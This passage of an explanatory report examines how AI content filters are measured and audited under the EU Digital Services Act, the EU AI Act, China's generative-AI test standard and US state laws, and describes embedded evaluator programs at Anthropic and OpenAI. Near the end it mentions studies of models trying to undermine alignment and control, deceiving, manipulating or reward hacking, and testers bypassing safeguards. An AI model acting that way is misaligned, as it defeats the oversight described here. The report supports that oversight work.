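The implied shares also show that the samples aren't comparable. Three quarters of the items in X's sample would have been prohibited, which can't be true of ordinary posts, so X's precision would be far lower on a random sample of its traffic. All the implied figures are approximate because of rounding.

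Very large platforms must also break the numbers down by language. Pinterest gave no breakdown, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave one by country instead. Even simple counts differed between sources. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its rules, excluding ads, but the public EU database where platforms must log each decision contained about 170,000.

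### What Anthropic and OpenAI have filed

Anthropic's first filing, for May to December 2025, covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for Claude as a whole. The company published its numbers in a spreadsheet, and the accompanying overview contains no error rate. Anthropic says the filing counts actions by its own detection systems and web addresses that its outside search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions.

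The company fairly notes that the templates don't always suit Claude.ai. They were designed for services where people post things for others to see, and have fields for demoting a post, labeling it or stopping payments to its author. A fallback to a weaker model would have to go under "other", if it counted at all. But precision and recall are as meaningful for a chatbot's filter as for a social network's.

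OpenAI's reports cover more. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the catalog of custom chatbots called GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments to remove content or provide information that year.

The letter also explains how OpenAI counts actions and complaints. If OpenAI removes an item and closes the account behind it, that counts as two actions. A warning to a user counts as a suspension of service, so the number of suspensions will be higher than the number of people who lost access. Complaints appear under the category the complainant chose, even if OpenAI later decided that the content broke a different rule.

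For 2024, before the templates became mandatory, OpenAI wrote a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" that contains no error rate. It cites a 42% improvement in the area under the precision-recall curve on an internal test but doesn't give the starting value, so the classifier could have gone from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.65 to 0.92.

OpenAI scans every image and video that users upload to its consumer services for child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews what the classifiers flag. It could therefore have reported at least one real precision figure, the share of flags that reviewers confirm.

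Anthropic publishes some of its most useful figures voluntarily, outside these filings. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. Users filed 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%, and successful appeals rose from 0.12% to 0.37% of bans. These increases could mean that more bans were mistaken, that reviewers became more willing to reverse them, or that different kinds of users appealed. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

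Anthropic now also reports how it found suspected child sexual abuse material. Of 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in those six months, 12,614 came from matching hashes and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. The classifier added about 16% to what hash matching found. A service with only a hash filter would miss at least that much, since the classifier must have missed some too.

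The Act also requires services to let people report illegal content, and to respond. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this in September 2025 with an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin, and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reports came from one account and two conversations, so they are more like one or two trials than 20 independent ones. Still, user reports are one of the few ways to learn what filters miss, provided someone reads them.

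### Independent audits of ChatGPT

Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have extra duties, including an independent audit. ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users, and the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Anthropic said Claude's EU audience was "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025, so the company does not have to prepare for such an audit unless that changes.

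OpenAI will have to undergo an audit at least once a year and respond to the auditor's recommendations, as Search Engine Journal explains. The company hires and pays the auditor, who can demand access to internal data and premises. OpenAI must then publish the audit report but can remove confidential information. The audit covers compliance with the Act, including its reporting rules, so an auditor could ask how OpenAI calculated its precision and recall. The Act sets no maximum error rate for filters.

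It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people use ChatGPT as a chatbot, which doesn't necessarily search the web. The designation doesn't appear to separate chat from search. OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, OpenAI described only "ChatGPT search" as a search service under the Act.

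If the audit covers only search, the auditor might check how OpenAI blocks illegal websites but never look at the classifiers that screen conversations about viruses or suicide. ChatGPT also seems not to have to report error rates by language, because it is classed as a search engine and the templates require that breakdown only from very large platforms. This gap matters because several of the guard models tested in earlier benchmarks performed much worse outside English.

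Regulators can inspect more than the auditor can. The Commission supervises ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and can examine the service's functions and any related system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. Vetted academic researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. A study of how many dangerous conversations a filter misses might qualify. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is of little use because nearly all conversations are private.

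Audits of other services give some idea of what to expect. KPMG compared the audit reports from the 2024–25 round and found that transparency reporting remained a common problem. Forty-three percent of the reports were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they reported. The Commission had by then sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, but only three had concluded, one with a fine.

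### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide or use these systems must normally keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but under a political agreement reported by The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027, and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys.

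An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk by default, so this duty doesn't cover most of the exchanges that content filters screen. The minimum period may also be too short for an auditor's needs. OpenAI, for example, banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account about eight months before the attack.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through its API or source code.

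These powers would let the Commission test a filter thoroughly if it suspected a serious risk. But developers don't have to regularly submit false-positive rates or recall, so outsiders would learn about a filter's errors only if the Commission investigated and published its findings.

### China's numerical limits

China has set limits on how often a generative AI service may answer wrongly or refuse wrongly. They come from TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024. It formed the basis for GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025 and may differ in some details. The 2024 document has these minimums:

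| Type of question | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn at random | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could produce unsafe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row is unusual because it limits false positives as well as misses. Its questions cover subjects such as Chinese politics, religion and history, where a cautious operator might otherwise refuse everything. The 5% limit isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its weapons filter, because the limit applies to questions chosen to be sensitive, while Anthropic's rate covers all traffic.

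The provider writes the question bank and can do the testing itself or hire an outside firm. It submits the results to the regulator, not the public, as part of registering the service. Unsafe content includes material that the Chinese government considers politically harmful, so a high score may partly measure censorship.

Samples of 300 questions can't enforce a 5% limit on wrongful refusals very precisely. A service that wrongly refuses exactly 5% of such questions would pass a little more than half the time. One that wrongly refuses 7% would still pass about one time in ten, and a provider that could redraw the sample after each failure would probably pass within ten attempts. An outside tester with a secret question bank would prevent the provider from redrawing samples or training on the questions.

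### State laws in the United States

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' November 2026 summary lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

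Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits.

The main duties in these laws concern severe risks, not the everyday accuracy of filters. If a company's published framework lists classifiers as a safeguard, an auditor can check that claim, but may confirm only that the classifiers exist and run as described. A framework that promised, say, 95% recall on a specified test would be much easier to audit. Developers have an incentive to avoid such precise promises because they are easier to break.

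An incident report is also a poor guide to error rates because it describes one failure that somebody noticed. Harmless requests that a filter blocks will rarely count as incidents, so these laws encourage companies to reduce misses more than false positives.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Some risks arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

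Amodei voluntarily committed Anthropic to this in the autumn of 2026. In an October update on independent evaluators, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

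METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an earlier review in which METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

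Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them. They will look for such attempts in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and ask whether a model's reasoning would reveal them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff working at OpenAI's offices will check how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

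Neither assignment is about content filters. A model can be honest even if the classifier around it blocks many harmless biology questions. But OpenAI's short description of the whole program mentions safeguards and monitoring systems as well as alignment, so another assessor or a later phase could cover filters.

METR's access at Anthropic is probably broad enough to include filter scores and samples of flagged traffic. But the review of automated research was about what the models themselves might do, and access to the data doesn't require METR to measure error rates. The government institutes that tested Fable 5's safeguards had a more direct interest in filters, but they looked for ways to bypass them, not for harmless requests that the filters blocked.

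### Independence and confidentiality

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and thinks the four groups are good choices, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

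OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated embedded evaluators across the industry. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but considers it a bad sign that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Calling the program a "first phase" does at least allow for wider access later. Apollo argued in September for employee-equivalent access, but in November it accepted a narrower scope and carefully called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

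A deeper problem is that the company chooses its evaluators and decides whether to invite them back, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may lose access that its competitors keep. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on earlier studies, which gives it useful knowledge of the company's systems but also a relationship to protect. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a procedure for resolving disputes. These should help with individual conflicts, but OpenAI still controls access.

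Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank examiners, but a bank can't send its examiners home, because they work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's position depends on a voluntary commitment. Amodei seems to accept that this isn't enough in the long run, since the principles he proposes for legislation include embedded evaluators and mandatory testing and auditing.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some findings secret. A report that a filter misses requests written in a certain style would help attackers until the company fixed the filter, but a short delay and narrow redactions can deal with this. Measuring recall on real traffic also requires an evaluator to read private conversations. To limit the exposure, the evaluator could read a small random sample on the company's premises and publish only totals.

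Redaction can also hide bad results, and a reader who sees a blacked-out number can't tell why it was removed. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This protection is useful even when an evaluator can't publish the number. If Apollo asked for a filter's false-positive rate and OpenAI refused, Apollo could presumably tell the public that it had not been allowed to see the rate.
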